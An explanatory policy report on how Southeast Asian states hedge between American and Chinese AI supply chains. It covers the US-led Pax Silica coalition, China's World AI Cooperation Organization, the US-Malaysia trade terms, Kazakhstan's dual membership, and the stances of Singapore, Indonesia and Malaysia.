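# How ASEAN States Hedge Between American and Chinese AI Ecosystems

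## What does it mean to hedge between two AI ecosystems?

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a regional bloc of eleven countries: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. Five of them founded it in 1967, and the newest member, Timor-Leste, joined in October 2025. Parameswaran (2026) notes in *Southeast Asia Multialignment Agency and Hedging Bets Beyond US-China Flux* that Southeast Asia as a whole has the world's fifth-largest economy and third-largest population. Some of the busiest sea lanes also run through the region.

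None of these countries builds AI at the frontier, so they get it from abroad, mostly from the United States and China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), drawing on an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes about ninety percent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI to those two countries. All fifty of the top-ranked foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, also come from them.

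Most ASEAN governments buy AI technology from both the United States and China and avoid committing to either. Scholars of international relations call this hedging, which means keeping useful ties with both rival powers to limit the loss if either turns hostile or unreliable. Meanwhile, Washington has begun recruiting members for Pax Silica, its coalition on AI supply chains, and Beijing has begun recruiting for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

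### ASEAN's consensus rule and the habit of not choosing

ASEAN's Charter, in force since 2008, makes "consultation and consensus" the basic principle of decision-making. No parliament can pass laws for the members, and a majority of members cannot outvote a minority. A proposal goes through when no member objects firmly enough to stop it. If the members cannot agree, the matter goes to the leaders' summit, which may decide how to settle it. For economic commitments, the Charter allows a looser formula, "ASEAN minus X", in which some members go ahead and the rest follow later, but the members must first agree by consensus to use it.

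Under that rule, ASEAN cannot take its members into an American or Chinese technology bloc if any of them objects. It also cannot easily adopt common AI rules stricter than its least willing member will accept. Individual governments therefore do most of the hedging, each in its own way, and ASEAN helps mainly by never forcing them to choose a side.

Southeast Asian governments were hedging between the United States and China before the AI race began. Singh (2025), in *Southeast Asia's Response to the US-China Rivalry*, sums up their position with a phrase that officials in the region have long used, "We do not want to choose sides", and describes how they look to the United States for security and to China for trade and growth. The ANU Southeast Asia Institute's *Geo-economics, Southeast Asia style* traces this preference to domestic politics. Governments in the region need growth to stay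 in power, so they pick and choose among economic partners and treat security mostly as a way to protect that growth.

### What scholars mean by hedging

The term "hedging" comes from finance, where an investor hedges by taking a second position that will gain if the first one loses. Goh, in *Meeting the China challenge* (2005), applied it to Southeast Asia's dealings with the great powers and described a middle position that spares a state from siding with one power at the obvious expense of another. According to Haacke, in *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia* (2019), Goh saw Southeast Asian governments doing this in practice by engaging closely with China while helping to keep American forces in the region as a counterweight.

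In 2008, Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, defined hedging more precisely. Under his definition, quoted in *The Hedgers* (Laïdi and Tiberghien, 2026), a hedging country pursues several policies meant to counteract one another, because the stakes are high and the outcome is uncertain. Kuik's later *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement* breaks hedging into three parts: actively signaling that one takes no side, spreading economic and strategic ties widely, and combining deferential and defiant measures to keep a fallback if things go wrong.

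Hedging falls between two older strategies, balancing and bandwagoning. A state that balances joins one power against another, which in AI would mean helping Washington shut out Chinese suppliers or helping Beijing shut out American ones. A state that bandwagons attaches itself to one power for profit or safety, and would adopt that power's chips, clouds and rules as a package. Plain neutrality is harder to distinguish from hedging, since a neutral state also declines to take sides. But a hedger has to work at its relations with both powers and maintain a fallback, while a neutral state can simply stand back. Laïdi and Tiberghien also contrast hedging with the non-aligned movement of the Cold War. Many of that movement's members relied on American food aid, whereas today's larger hedgers have money and trade of their own to bargain with.

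Critics object that the concept is broad enough to fit almost any conduct. Haacke argues that if hedging covers everything between full balancing and full bandwagoning, it becomes a very large leftover category that predictably includes most of Southeast Asia. Scholars disagree, for example, about whether Vietnam hedges. Kuik classed it as a heavy hedger, Lim and Cooper denied that it was hedging at all and put it among America's emerging partners, and Chen and Yang left it off their list of hedgers for other reasons. Haacke found that the literature consistently treated only Singapore as a hedger. Three years later, Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) still called the meaning of the term deeply contested.

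Scholars have made two main attempts to repair the concept of hedging. Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing Hedging* (2015), count only signals that leave both great powers unsure how far a state shares their security interests, and exclude anything that requires no sacrifice from the state. Haacke argues that a state hedges against a risk, which is a danger that may arrive, and balances against a threat, which it believes has already arrived. To tell hedging from balancing, he looks at how leaders talk about the danger, what military preparations they make, and whether they leave their future alignment ambiguous.

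Much current writing about AI uses "hedging" more loosely than Lim and Cooper do. A ministry that buys American cloud services and a Chinese model because each was the cheapest on offer has diversified its suppliers, but by their definition it has not hedged, because it gave up nothing to do so. Stronger evidence of hedging would be a government passing over the cheapest bid, turning down an exclusive deal or paying for duplicate systems in order to keep a second supplier. The broader sense of the word is still useful for describing what ASEAN states buy and from whom, but these purchases alone do not show a strategy.

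Kuik observes that governments almost never admit to hedging, partly because the word suggests double-dealing and partly because announcing a precaution against a partner reveals distrust. They use terms like "non-aligned" or "bamboo diplomacy" instead, so observers have to infer hedging from what governments do.

Hedging can also fail. In *When Hedging Fails* (2025), Korolev says the symptoms are that a state has fewer options, relies more on one protector, and loses its fallbacks just when it needs them. He expects hedging to be easy while the outcome of the rivalry is unclear and to get harder as the powers become more hostile to each other. Laïdi and Tiberghien are more hopeful, at least for large states, and think that enough states hedging in parallel can change what the great powers find worth doing. This disagreement matters for AI, where very few firms provide the most important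 supplies.

### The layers of an AI ecosystem

An AI ecosystem is the linked set of chips, cloud services, models, applications and standards supplied mainly by one country's firms. Hedging in AI differs from buying rice from two exporters because these layers depend on one another. Changing suppliers is also harder in some layers than in others.

| Layer | What it contains | What holds a user to one supplier |
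|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that train and run models | Few makers, export controls, software written for one family of chips |
| Data centers and cloud | Servers, power, and computing capacity for rent | Long contracts, the cost of moving stored data |
| Models | Trained systems such as OpenAI's GPT or Alibaba's Qwen | Little, if the user can download the model; more, if it runs only on the developer's servers |
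| Applications | Chatbots, office software, medical or payment tools | Staff habits, connections to other software |
| Data rules | Laws on where firms keep data and who may see it | The cost of rebuilding systems to satisfy a different law |
| Standards | Technical specifications and accepted tests | Engineers, documents and certificates that fit one system |

Suppose a bank in Jakarta runs Qwen on processors from the American firm Nvidia. Qwen is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's servers. The bank has hedged its choice of model, because if relations with China soured, it could keep using its copy or switch to an American open-weight model after some weeks of testing. But it is locked in on hardware, because it would have no similarly easy replacement if Washington cut off the chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic,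 Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that even where a substitute chip exists on paper, switching may require rewriting software and retraining engineers.

The same work suggests measuring a country's independence by whether it can change suppliers, protect its data, audit the systems it uses, keep essential services running through a disruption and negotiate access on acceptable terms. A country might meet these criteria for models but not for chips. Counting the American and Chinese products it uses would not reveal this difference.

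Governments seem to decide layer by layer. *Southeast Asian Responses to U.S.-China Tech Competition* (Kuik, 2024) found that Vietnam, and to some extent Singapore, kept China out of their 5G networks while cooperating with it in other areas. Kuik calls this heavier hedging. Under Haacke's distinction, Vietnam's exclusion of China might count as balancing within one layer, if Hanoi regarded Chinese network equipment as a present threat and not just a possible one.

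In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that some kinds of technological strength leave more room for maneuver than others. South Korea's chip industry sits in costly factories that depend on both powers. Singapore's strengths in data governance and standards are easier to recombine with new partners. The argument has some merit, but Tran also counts among Singapore's assets the large data centers that Amazon, Google and Microsoft operate there. These make Singapore central to the region's data traffic but also dependent on three American companies.

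### Leverage, fragmentation and arbitrage

Governments and developers are still working out AI safety norms, which are shared expectations, binding or not, about how AI should be tested, restricted or overseen. One such norm would be that developers check, before releasing a new model, whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. States that keep ties with both AI powers could affect these norms in at least three compatible ways.

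States that hedge might gain leverage, the ability to obtain a concession because the other side would lose something by refusing. The states best placed to do so are middle powers, which are too weak to set the terms of AI development alone but have assets that great powers want. Definitions vary. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for places that host no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making still affects how companies deploy AI. Singapore is the only ASEAN member in its sample. Kuik reserves "middle power" for states that can launch an initiative, turn it into regular cooperation and make that cooperation count, and calls any state caught between rival powers a "middle state". Laos, for example, is certainly a middle state, but it would be a stretch to call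 it a middle power.

The argument that hedging gives states leverage rests on competition for customers. American officials want Southeast Asia to adopt American AI, and an analysis in Fulcrum, a Singapore-based commentary site, warns that pressing too hard could drive countries toward Chinese suppliers. Tran adds a safety argument, that a third country with trusted auditors has something to offer when neither great power can check the other's systems. Laïdi and Tiberghien use "hedging power" to mean a sustained hedger's ability to achieve its own goals and shape the wider order. Yet they also report that Vietnam and Indonesia, two of their eight leading hedgers, accommodated American demands when the Trump administration threatened tariffs in 2025, because both countries depended on trade with the United States. Goh's early work had already distinguished states that hedge because they are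 able to from those that hedge out of necessity.

Showing leverage over safety norms would require a change in a text, test or product that an ASEAN state asked for, that a great power or large developer had resisted, and that happened at least partly because the state could have gone elsewhere. A seat at a summit or a signature on somebody else's declaration would not be enough. But Korolev notes that successful hedging often produces no visible event. If Washington never made a demand because it expected a refusal, there would be no record of it, so an absence of visible concessions is weaker evidence against leverage than it looks.

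Fragmented evaluation regimes would be a drawback of hedging. An evaluation regime consists of the tests, standards and testing bodies whose results a government accepts as evidence about an AI system. If ASEAN states accept American evidence for American systems and Chinese evidence for Chinese ones, nobody may be able to compare the two. Strong signs of fragmentation would be a developer having to repeat a test because one government refuses results that another accepts, or two regimes reaching opposite verdicts on the same model with no agreed way to reconcile them. Differences in wording would be weak evidence. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that compliance in AI is divisible, meaning that a company can sell an identical model everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents, which costs little. They also cite the reply that safety measures for the most advanced models change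 the model itself, and that developers would rather apply one strict version worldwide than maintain several. If the reply is right, separate regimes would quickly become expensive.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to another jurisdiction to escape a stricter rule. A hedging state could attract such activity by staying on good terms with both the country that wrote the rule and the firms that want to avoid it. New data centers in Southeast Asia do not by themselves prove arbitrage, since land, electricity and local demand might explain them. The evidence has to include a stricter rule in the place the activity left, a move that followed the rule, and some sign that the rule was the reason. Surveys of intent are not enough because they do not show that anyone moved. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which 16 percent of AI start-ups said they were considering either halting AI development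 or relocating because of the European Union's AI Act, but that figure does not separate the two groups.

There must also be a rule that companies want to escape. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models. American export controls on advanced chips give companies a much stronger motive to move than most safety laws have so far.

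## What do the United States and China offer, and what do they ask?

The United States and China both want other countries to build AI on their technology. Washington has organized a coalition around AI supply chains, promotes complete American systems for export, and uses trade deals to win support for its security policies. Beijing has founded an international organization and offers training, regional cooperation centers, and models that anyone can download. Most of the signed documents are short and vague, so Southeast Asian governments also have to use officials' remarks to judge what each power expects.

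### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The United States launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025, when it signed a declaration in Washington with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. A think-tank timeline, ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), listed 25 signatories by August 2026, including Singapore and the Philippines.

In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025), signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across every layer of AI technology, from minerals and energy to the most advanced models. In return, they agree to reduce "excessive dependencies", coordinate against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), and cooperate on screening investments. They also promise to help each other enforce "our respective policies"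 on sensitive technology, which leaves each government with its own rules. The text does not mention China or forbid buying from it.

*Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) described the declaration as non-binding when Singapore signed. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* treats it as a declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. A signatory that ignored the declaration would break no law, but Washington could still leave that country out of projects.

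Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, described a more demanding arrangement in January 2026. He expects members to agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to the Hudson Institute transcript *Pax Silica* (2026). Washington does not want to integrate its supply chains with a partner and then learn that a foreign military owns the partner's biggest port. Helberg also mentioned limits on dependency that would tighten over time, and "pretty strict standards" that members would have to put into practice.

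The promised benefits are joint projects in energy, minerals, chip manufacturing and logistics. The United States would try these with a few partners at a time and expand the ones that worked. Helberg said talks had also begun on preferential market access, starting with minerals. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found few tangible outcomes so far, though it considered those few notable. One was a training initiative with Stanford University.

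At a second summit in June 2026, the United States introduced a looser document, the AI Opportunity Statement, which governments can sign without joining Pax Silica. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that 35 countries signed it. The text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, commits signatories to three priorities: regulation that favors innovation, wider cooperation on AI supply chains, and more private investment in data centers, computing power and models. Signatories will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack".

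The statement does not use the word "safety", and it mentions testing only as something that companies and citizens should be able to do with AI systems. It does not require anyone to evaluate a model before release. A signatory could still require this, but Washington could then argue that the rule went against the promised "pro-growth regulatory environment".

### Complete packages and trade deals

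The American AI Exports Program is the commercial side of this policy. Through it, the Department of Commerce promotes full-stack packages, which range from chips and cloud services to models and applications. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis describes Pax Silica as the front end of this effort. Helberg told the Hudson audience that American-led systems must become "the global default" and compared the contest to one between app stores, where the store with the most apps wins.

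Whether they can buy the layers separately matters a great deal to hedging states. Cory (2025), in *Codeveloping the Model*, asks whether the American offer is a fixed package or lets buyers choose parts and combine them with local products. ASEAN governments would benefit from being able to choose, because they could run a Chinese or home-built model on American chips, while a fixed package would tie their choice of model to their choice of chip. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, has said that the program should meet customers "where they are" and help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American technology. Cory found that ASEAN governments were still waiting to learn what this would mean in practice.

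Helberg acknowledged that exporting technology helps the United States gain market share but also makes the technology available to more users, including some Washington does not trust. The department therefore wants safeguards on these exports. A buyer of advanced chips can expect conditions on who may use them, even if it never signs the Pax Silica Declaration.

Washington has cut some of the free help it used to give. Cory reports that the Trump administration ended an aid project on digital policy in the Philippines that included work on AI. It also ended a program with Singapore that had trained officials from across Southeast Asia since 2012. It kept the ASEAN-U.S. Partnership Program, which supports regional policymaking.

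Tariffs give Washington another way to press its requests, and Helberg called them "probably our biggest source of leverage". The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the United States and Malaysia signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, shows how this can work. Malaysia received limits on American tariffs and accepted several clauses on economic security:

- If the United States restricts imports from a third country for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia is to adopt a measure of equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. The clause refers to a shared security concern, which gives Malaysia some room to argue that a particular concern is not shared.
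- Malaysia is to cooperate with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them.
- Malaysia is to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with a country that jeopardizes essential American interests.
- If Malaysia signs a new preferential trade deal with such a country and consultations fail, the United States may end the agreement and restore its tariffs.

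These clauses go much further than anything in the Pax Silica Declaration. But the agreement could not take effect until each government had completed its domestic procedures and notified the other, so the signature alone does not establish that Malaysia is legally bound. The clauses are therefore stronger evidence of what Washington asks for than of Malaysia's current obligations.

### WAICO and China's other offers

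Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports ten African and twelve Asian signatories, along with Russia, Brazil, Cuba and others. Indonesia and Laos were among the Asian signatories.

According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organization that promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua called all 29 signatories founding members. About a month later, there were 38 signatories, according to a South China Morning Post count in The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells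 countries to choose*. Countries usually have to ratify a treaty after signing it, so neither figure shows how many have accepted legal obligations.

Those obligations appear light. *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) examined Kazakhstan's published legal summary of the agreement. The summary describes civilian cooperation, narrowing technological gaps between countries, and common approaches to governance, standards and safety. It mentions no commitments on sharing data, access to computing power, government purchasing or controlled technology. A government that joins therefore takes on few formal obligations, but it is not guaranteed a supply of anything.

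China's practical help comes mostly through other channels. Beijing has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, though The Next Web notes that only state media have reported the figure. In Nanning, near the Vietnamese border, the China-ASEAN AI Application Cooperation Center connects Chinese companies with customers in the region. By November 2025, it had signed more than 65 projects and collected over 450 possible uses for AI, from farming to hospitals, according to Cory. Only 16 of those projects had ASEAN partners.

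Some Chinese companies also rent out computing power across the border. Xinhua's *Practical cooperation, digital ties chart China-ASEAN course for shared future* (2026) describes Runjian, whose marketing manager said ASEAN firms could use models and processors in Nanning without building large data centers. The manager counted more than 80 such computing projects. The company also uses drones and AI to inspect nearly 3,000 solar power sites in Malaysia. These are the supplier's own figures, reported by state media, but the work is specific and customers can see whether it saves them money.

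China's cheapest offer is its open-weight models, which anyone can download without joining WAICO. The Next Web reported that Alibaba's Qwen family passed three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. Download counts exaggerate the number of users because automated systems may fetch the same model repeatedly, but the gap is still large.

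This openness may not last. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* notes that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its leading models. If Beijing did so, a country that relied on future Chinese releases would have only the versions it already had.

### The reasons each government gives

Helberg presented Pax Silica as a response to rivals who use supply chains for coercion, saying that "dependency is being used as a leash". On this view, the United States needs reliable minerals, chips and factories to stay ahead in AI, and its partners become safer by relying less on China. He insisted it was "an America strategy" and not a China strategy, but the remarks about dumping and about technology leaking to "entities of concern" seem clearly aimed at China.

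Besides this concern for security, the administration dislikes international regulation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to shift the conversation on AI "from safety to opportunity". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described Kratsios's speech as a rejection of global governance in favor of "real AI sovereignty".

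China's leaders also speak of sovereignty. A Chinese position paper from July 2026, which The Next Web quotes, says that every country has the right to choose its own path in digital technology. President Xi Jinping argued at the Shanghai conference that no single country should monopolize AI. At a United Nations meeting earlier that month, China described its low-cost models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States argued at the same meeting that heavy regulation would hold back breakthroughs.

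The two governments mean different things by sovereignty. To American officials, it means that a country runs its own AI on American technology. To Chinese officials, it means that other governments should not interfere with a country's choices, a principle that would protect both a decision to buy from China and Beijing's own controls at home. Cory suggests that many ASEAN policymakers care more about local expertise and the participation of their own companies. Neither superpower has made an enforceable promise of either.

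Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), says Washington already has a powerful network of allies, whereas Beijing needs to court other countries to build one. China's welcoming tone may therefore reflect its weaker starting position, and could change if its network gained enough members.

Both offers carry risks that the signed texts don't mention. Carnegie China's *ASEAN-China Digital Cooperation* (2025) warns that American pressure could force ASEAN countries to give up Chinese products, and that heavy reliance on China could weaken them in a crisis, such as one in the South China Sea. Its main example of American pressure is undersea cables, where Washington has lobbied Southeast Asian governments against Chinese suppliers, often with an implied threat of less investment or access to technology.

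### How Washington's position hardened

In January 2026, Helberg was relaxed about partners that also did business with China. Asked about countries that had worked with both powers, he said a "purity test" would quickly leave the United States without friends, and that the American approach would be "trust but verify". When a journalist asked whether countries such as Vietnam, Indonesia and Kazakhstan were too close to China to join, he said probably not, because "you have to meet people where they are". He added that minerals, for example, were much less sensitive than chip manufacturing.

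On 14 August, Reuters reported that it had seen a State Department draft letter setting much stricter terms for the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Under the draft, according to the Reuters story in TechCentral, signing the Pax Silica Declaration was "a commitment" that could not be combined with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An unnamed US official said the message was that "you can't have it both ways", though the draft did not name China.

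This changed the basis of the American objection. In January, Helberg had distinguished between technologies, so a country might work with China on minerals and with the United States on chips. Under the August draft, membership in an organization such as WAICO could be enough to exclude a country, whatever it bought or sold. But the wording left room for a government to argue that WAICO's expectations did not conflict with Washington's, and Kazakhstan's published summary would support that argument.

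The letter may never have been sent. The Next Web described it as still unsent shortly after the leak. On 10 September, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) found no public evidence that Kazakhstan had received such a demand.

Washington did, however, take a similar position in public. In October, AsiaOne carried a State Department statement that Pax Silica had no place for a country "substantively engaging" in rival AI initiatives, because Washington could not trust it as a partner. This statement had more weight than the leak because the department put its name to it. It was also a little looser than the draft, since a country that signed WAICO's agreement and then did almost nothing might not count as "substantively engaging". The department did not say how it would judge this or what a country would lose.

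### Kazakhstan's dual membership

Kazakhstan tested the American position before any ASEAN member did. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. As of 22 October, it was the only country in both, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defense think tank.

Kazakhstan depends on both powers for technology. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export license. Its two flagship Kazakh-language models are built on Meta's open weights. Chinese companies signed more than 70 commercial agreements with Kazakhstan in July, with a stated value above $15 billion. Some involved Huawei, and some concerned the Data Center Valley, a planned complex in Ekibastuz. Firebird, an American developer that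 works with Nvidia, had already signed agreements for the same complex in June, with a planned investment of $10 billion.

After the leak, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Xinhua that AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure" and described Kazakhstan's approach as aligned with Beijing's. The Times of Central Asia cautions that nothing directly connects these remarks to the American draft. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan and neighboring Uzbekistan were pushing back. On 18 August, four days after the leak, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to expand their work on AI, though they had probably planned this well before.

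Kazakhstan's dual membership also did not stop an American-backed project from moving forward. RUSI reports that on 2 October, seven weeks after the leak, a Firebird company and two Kazakh partners signed an initial agreement to build a data center. But the agreement does not guarantee that chips will be delivered, and Washington could still apply pressure later through export licenses without expelling Kazakhstan from any group.

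Kazakhstan's experience is therefore encouraging for hedgers, but ASEAN states may not get the same treatment. Kazakhstan mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American civilian reactor operators received. Helberg had already named minerals as an area where Washington could be flexible. Indonesia, with its nickel and copper, might hope for similar flexibility. Singapore, which has told reporters that it is considering WAICO, would be a harder case. Helberg credits it with a tenth of the world's semiconductor production, the part of the supply chain where the United States is least tolerant.

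### Comparing the demands

| Instrument | Legal form | Exclusivity | Data | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Non-binding declaration | None in the text; officials now object to substantive work with rival initiatives | "Trusted" cables, networks and data centers; no rule on where data stays | Talks on a shared definition of sensitive technology; no AI tests |
| AI Opportunity Statement | Non-binding statement | None in the text; the draft letter was addressed to its signatories | No specific duty | Regulation that favors innovation |
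| US-Malaysia trade agreement | Signed treaty text; needs further steps to enter into force | Washington may withdraw over certain rival trade deals | Consultation before certain digital trade deals | Alignment with American security restrictions |
| WAICO | Founding treaty | None in Kazakhstan's summary | None in Kazakhstan's summary | Common approaches to governance, standards and safety, in general terms |
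| Chinese open-weight models | Software license | None | Users can keep data on their own machines | None |

The United States asks for more exclusivity than China does, and it has more to withhold, since advanced chips are much harder to replace than downloaded models. Even without asking for a commitment, China may still gain leverage over its customers as they spend years buying its products and connecting their systems to them.

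The security of a country's data depends more on what it buys than on which groups it joins. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers does not have to send patient records anywhere. If the same hospital rents computing power in Nanning, it has to send its data to machines in China, where Chinese law applies. If it uses an American cloud provider, an American company holds its data, even when the servers are in Jakarta.

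The two powers differ most on standards. The Trump administration opposes working with international bodies on AI frameworks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), though a State Department official said talks with allies continued on some issues. WAICO, by contrast, lists common standards and safety among its aims. A small state that wants a say in international AI rules may find WAICO more attractive than a supply-chain coalition that does not plan to write any. It could also take its proposals to the United Nations, which held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026 and does not require members to choose a technology supplier.

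## Where does each ASEAN state stand?

Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed the agreement that founded WAICO, two have joined Pax Silica, and none has done both. These numbers make Southeast Asia look closer to Beijing than it is, because signing the WAICO agreement requires little of a government. Among the signatories, Indonesia says it should be able to take part in both groups, and Malaysia still accepts American conditions on chips.

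| Member | Pax Silica | WAICO, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brunei | No | Signed 31 July 2026 |
| Cambodia | No | Signed 16 July 2026 |
| Indonesia | No | Signed 16 July 2026 |
| Laos | No | Signed 16 July 2026 |
| Malaysia | No | Signed 16 July 2026 |
| Myanmar | No | Signed 16 July 2026 |
| Philippines | Signed 17 April 2026 | No known signature |
| Singapore | Signed 12 December 2025 | Invited; no known decision |
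| Thailand | No | No known signature |
| Timor-Leste | No | No known signature |
| Vietnam | No | Signed 31 July 2026 |

The entries for Malaysia and Myanmar rest mainly on Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026), since most accounts of the July ceremony name only a few of the signatories. Starr's list omits Pakistan, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes among the signatories in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). With Pakistan added, the list has twelve Asian founders, matching AsiaOne's count.

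Brunei and Vietnam joined two weeks later, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The ministry's announcements and Starr's list together identify 37 of WAICO's 38 signatories. The last could be Thailand or Timor-Leste, though either government would probably have announced it.

None of the seven ASEAN signatories had ratified the agreement by early November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) both reported that China was the first country to ratify it. Signing was a political gesture, and each ASEAN state could still avoid being bound by declining to ratify.

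### Singapore's unanswered invitation

Singapore has explained its position more fully than any other ASEAN member. It sent a senior civil servant, not a minister, to the Pax Silica summit in December 2025. Two days later, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) emphasized opportunities for companies and investors. In January 2026, a member of parliament asked what Singapore was contributing, which of its companies were involved and how the government would measure success. MDDI (2026) named no contributions, companies or targets. It said that Singapore pursued cooperation "on the basis of mutual benefit" and cited advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure as important industries for the country.

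By September, WAICO existed and members of parliament were asking where Singapore stood between WAICO and Pax Silica. On 9 September, the minister confirmed that Singapore had received an invitation (MDDI, 2026). The minister added that "there is no ASEAN position on either WAICO or Pax Silica", so Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and other international work on AI.

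The minister said the decision would depend on the initiative's objectives, the areas of common interest, how well it complements what Singapore already does, and Singapore's overall interests. None of these criteria depends on Washington's approval. The minister also called one-to-one comparisons between initiatives "less meaningful" than the overall relationship with each partner, citing a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China as examples. The minister also mentioned a United Nations-linked AI commission with members from both countries, and a digital program that Singapore started for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 governments.

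This closely fits Kuik's definition of hedging, since Singapore keeps wide ties and actively signals that it takes no side. The reply also describes the Pax Silica signature as one engagement among many, which leaves room for WAICO. But it gave no date for a decision, and AsiaOne reported in late October that Singapore was still undecided. The State Department had said that partners could not engage substantively in rival initiatives, and Singapore avoids testing that warning while it waits.

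Singapore has given up little by waiting so far, so its waiting would not count as hedging under Lim and Cooper's stricter definition. Joining WAICO despite the American warning would be a signal that risks much more, since American AI companies are investing in Singapore and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is setting up an office there. Singapore also has something to bargain with. Starr notes that it ranks third in the world, after the United States and China, in an index of AI capacity by Tortoise Media, a British news company.

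### Indonesia wants to belong to both

Indonesian officials have been more direct. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed the WAICO agreement in person. Starr quotes him as saying WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica because the two had "different orientations and priorities". In October, Mari Pangestu, the vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, told reporters: "We should be able to be part of both, put it that way." AsiaOne quotes her as saying Indonesia would then "choose the best system".

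Airlangga's argument is plausible on paper, since neither group's published terms rule out the other. But Indonesia cannot carry out its stated aim alone, because Washington decides who may join Pax Silica and has started to treat the two groups as rivals.

Indonesia may also expect too much from WAICO. Antara News' *Indonesia strengthens AI governance through WAICO membership* (2026), from the state news agency, presented founding membership as strengthening the country's global role. Angga Raka Prabowo, the deputy communications and digital affairs minister, called WAICO an integral part of "equitable technology transfer". WAICO's known terms include no commitment to such transfers, so any technology Indonesia receives will probably come through separate deals with China or Chinese companies.

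### Malaysia's two-supplier policy and the Huawei episode

Malaysia has applied its neutrality to specific chip suppliers. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) reports that a former trade and industry minister said neutrality includes access to chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. This matters more than a general promise not to take sides, because the United States has tried hardest to exclude Chinese products at the chip layer.

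The policy ran into trouble on 19 May 2025, when Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI hardware by 2026, as part of a national system that would also offer a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Less than a week earlier, the US Department of Commerce had warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicized the announcement as evidence that a complete package of Chinese AI technology had arrived.

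Within about a day, Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. The trade ministry then said the project was a private venture by Skyvast, a Malaysian company, and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

The timing suggests that American pressure, or fear of it, made the government retreat. A more innocent explanation is that a deputy minister had presented a private company's plan as national policy and her colleagues corrected the mistake. But a government confident in its right to buy from Huawei could have clarified that the project was private and still defended the purchase. Malaysia did not, which shows that declaring a right to buy from both sides is easier than using it.

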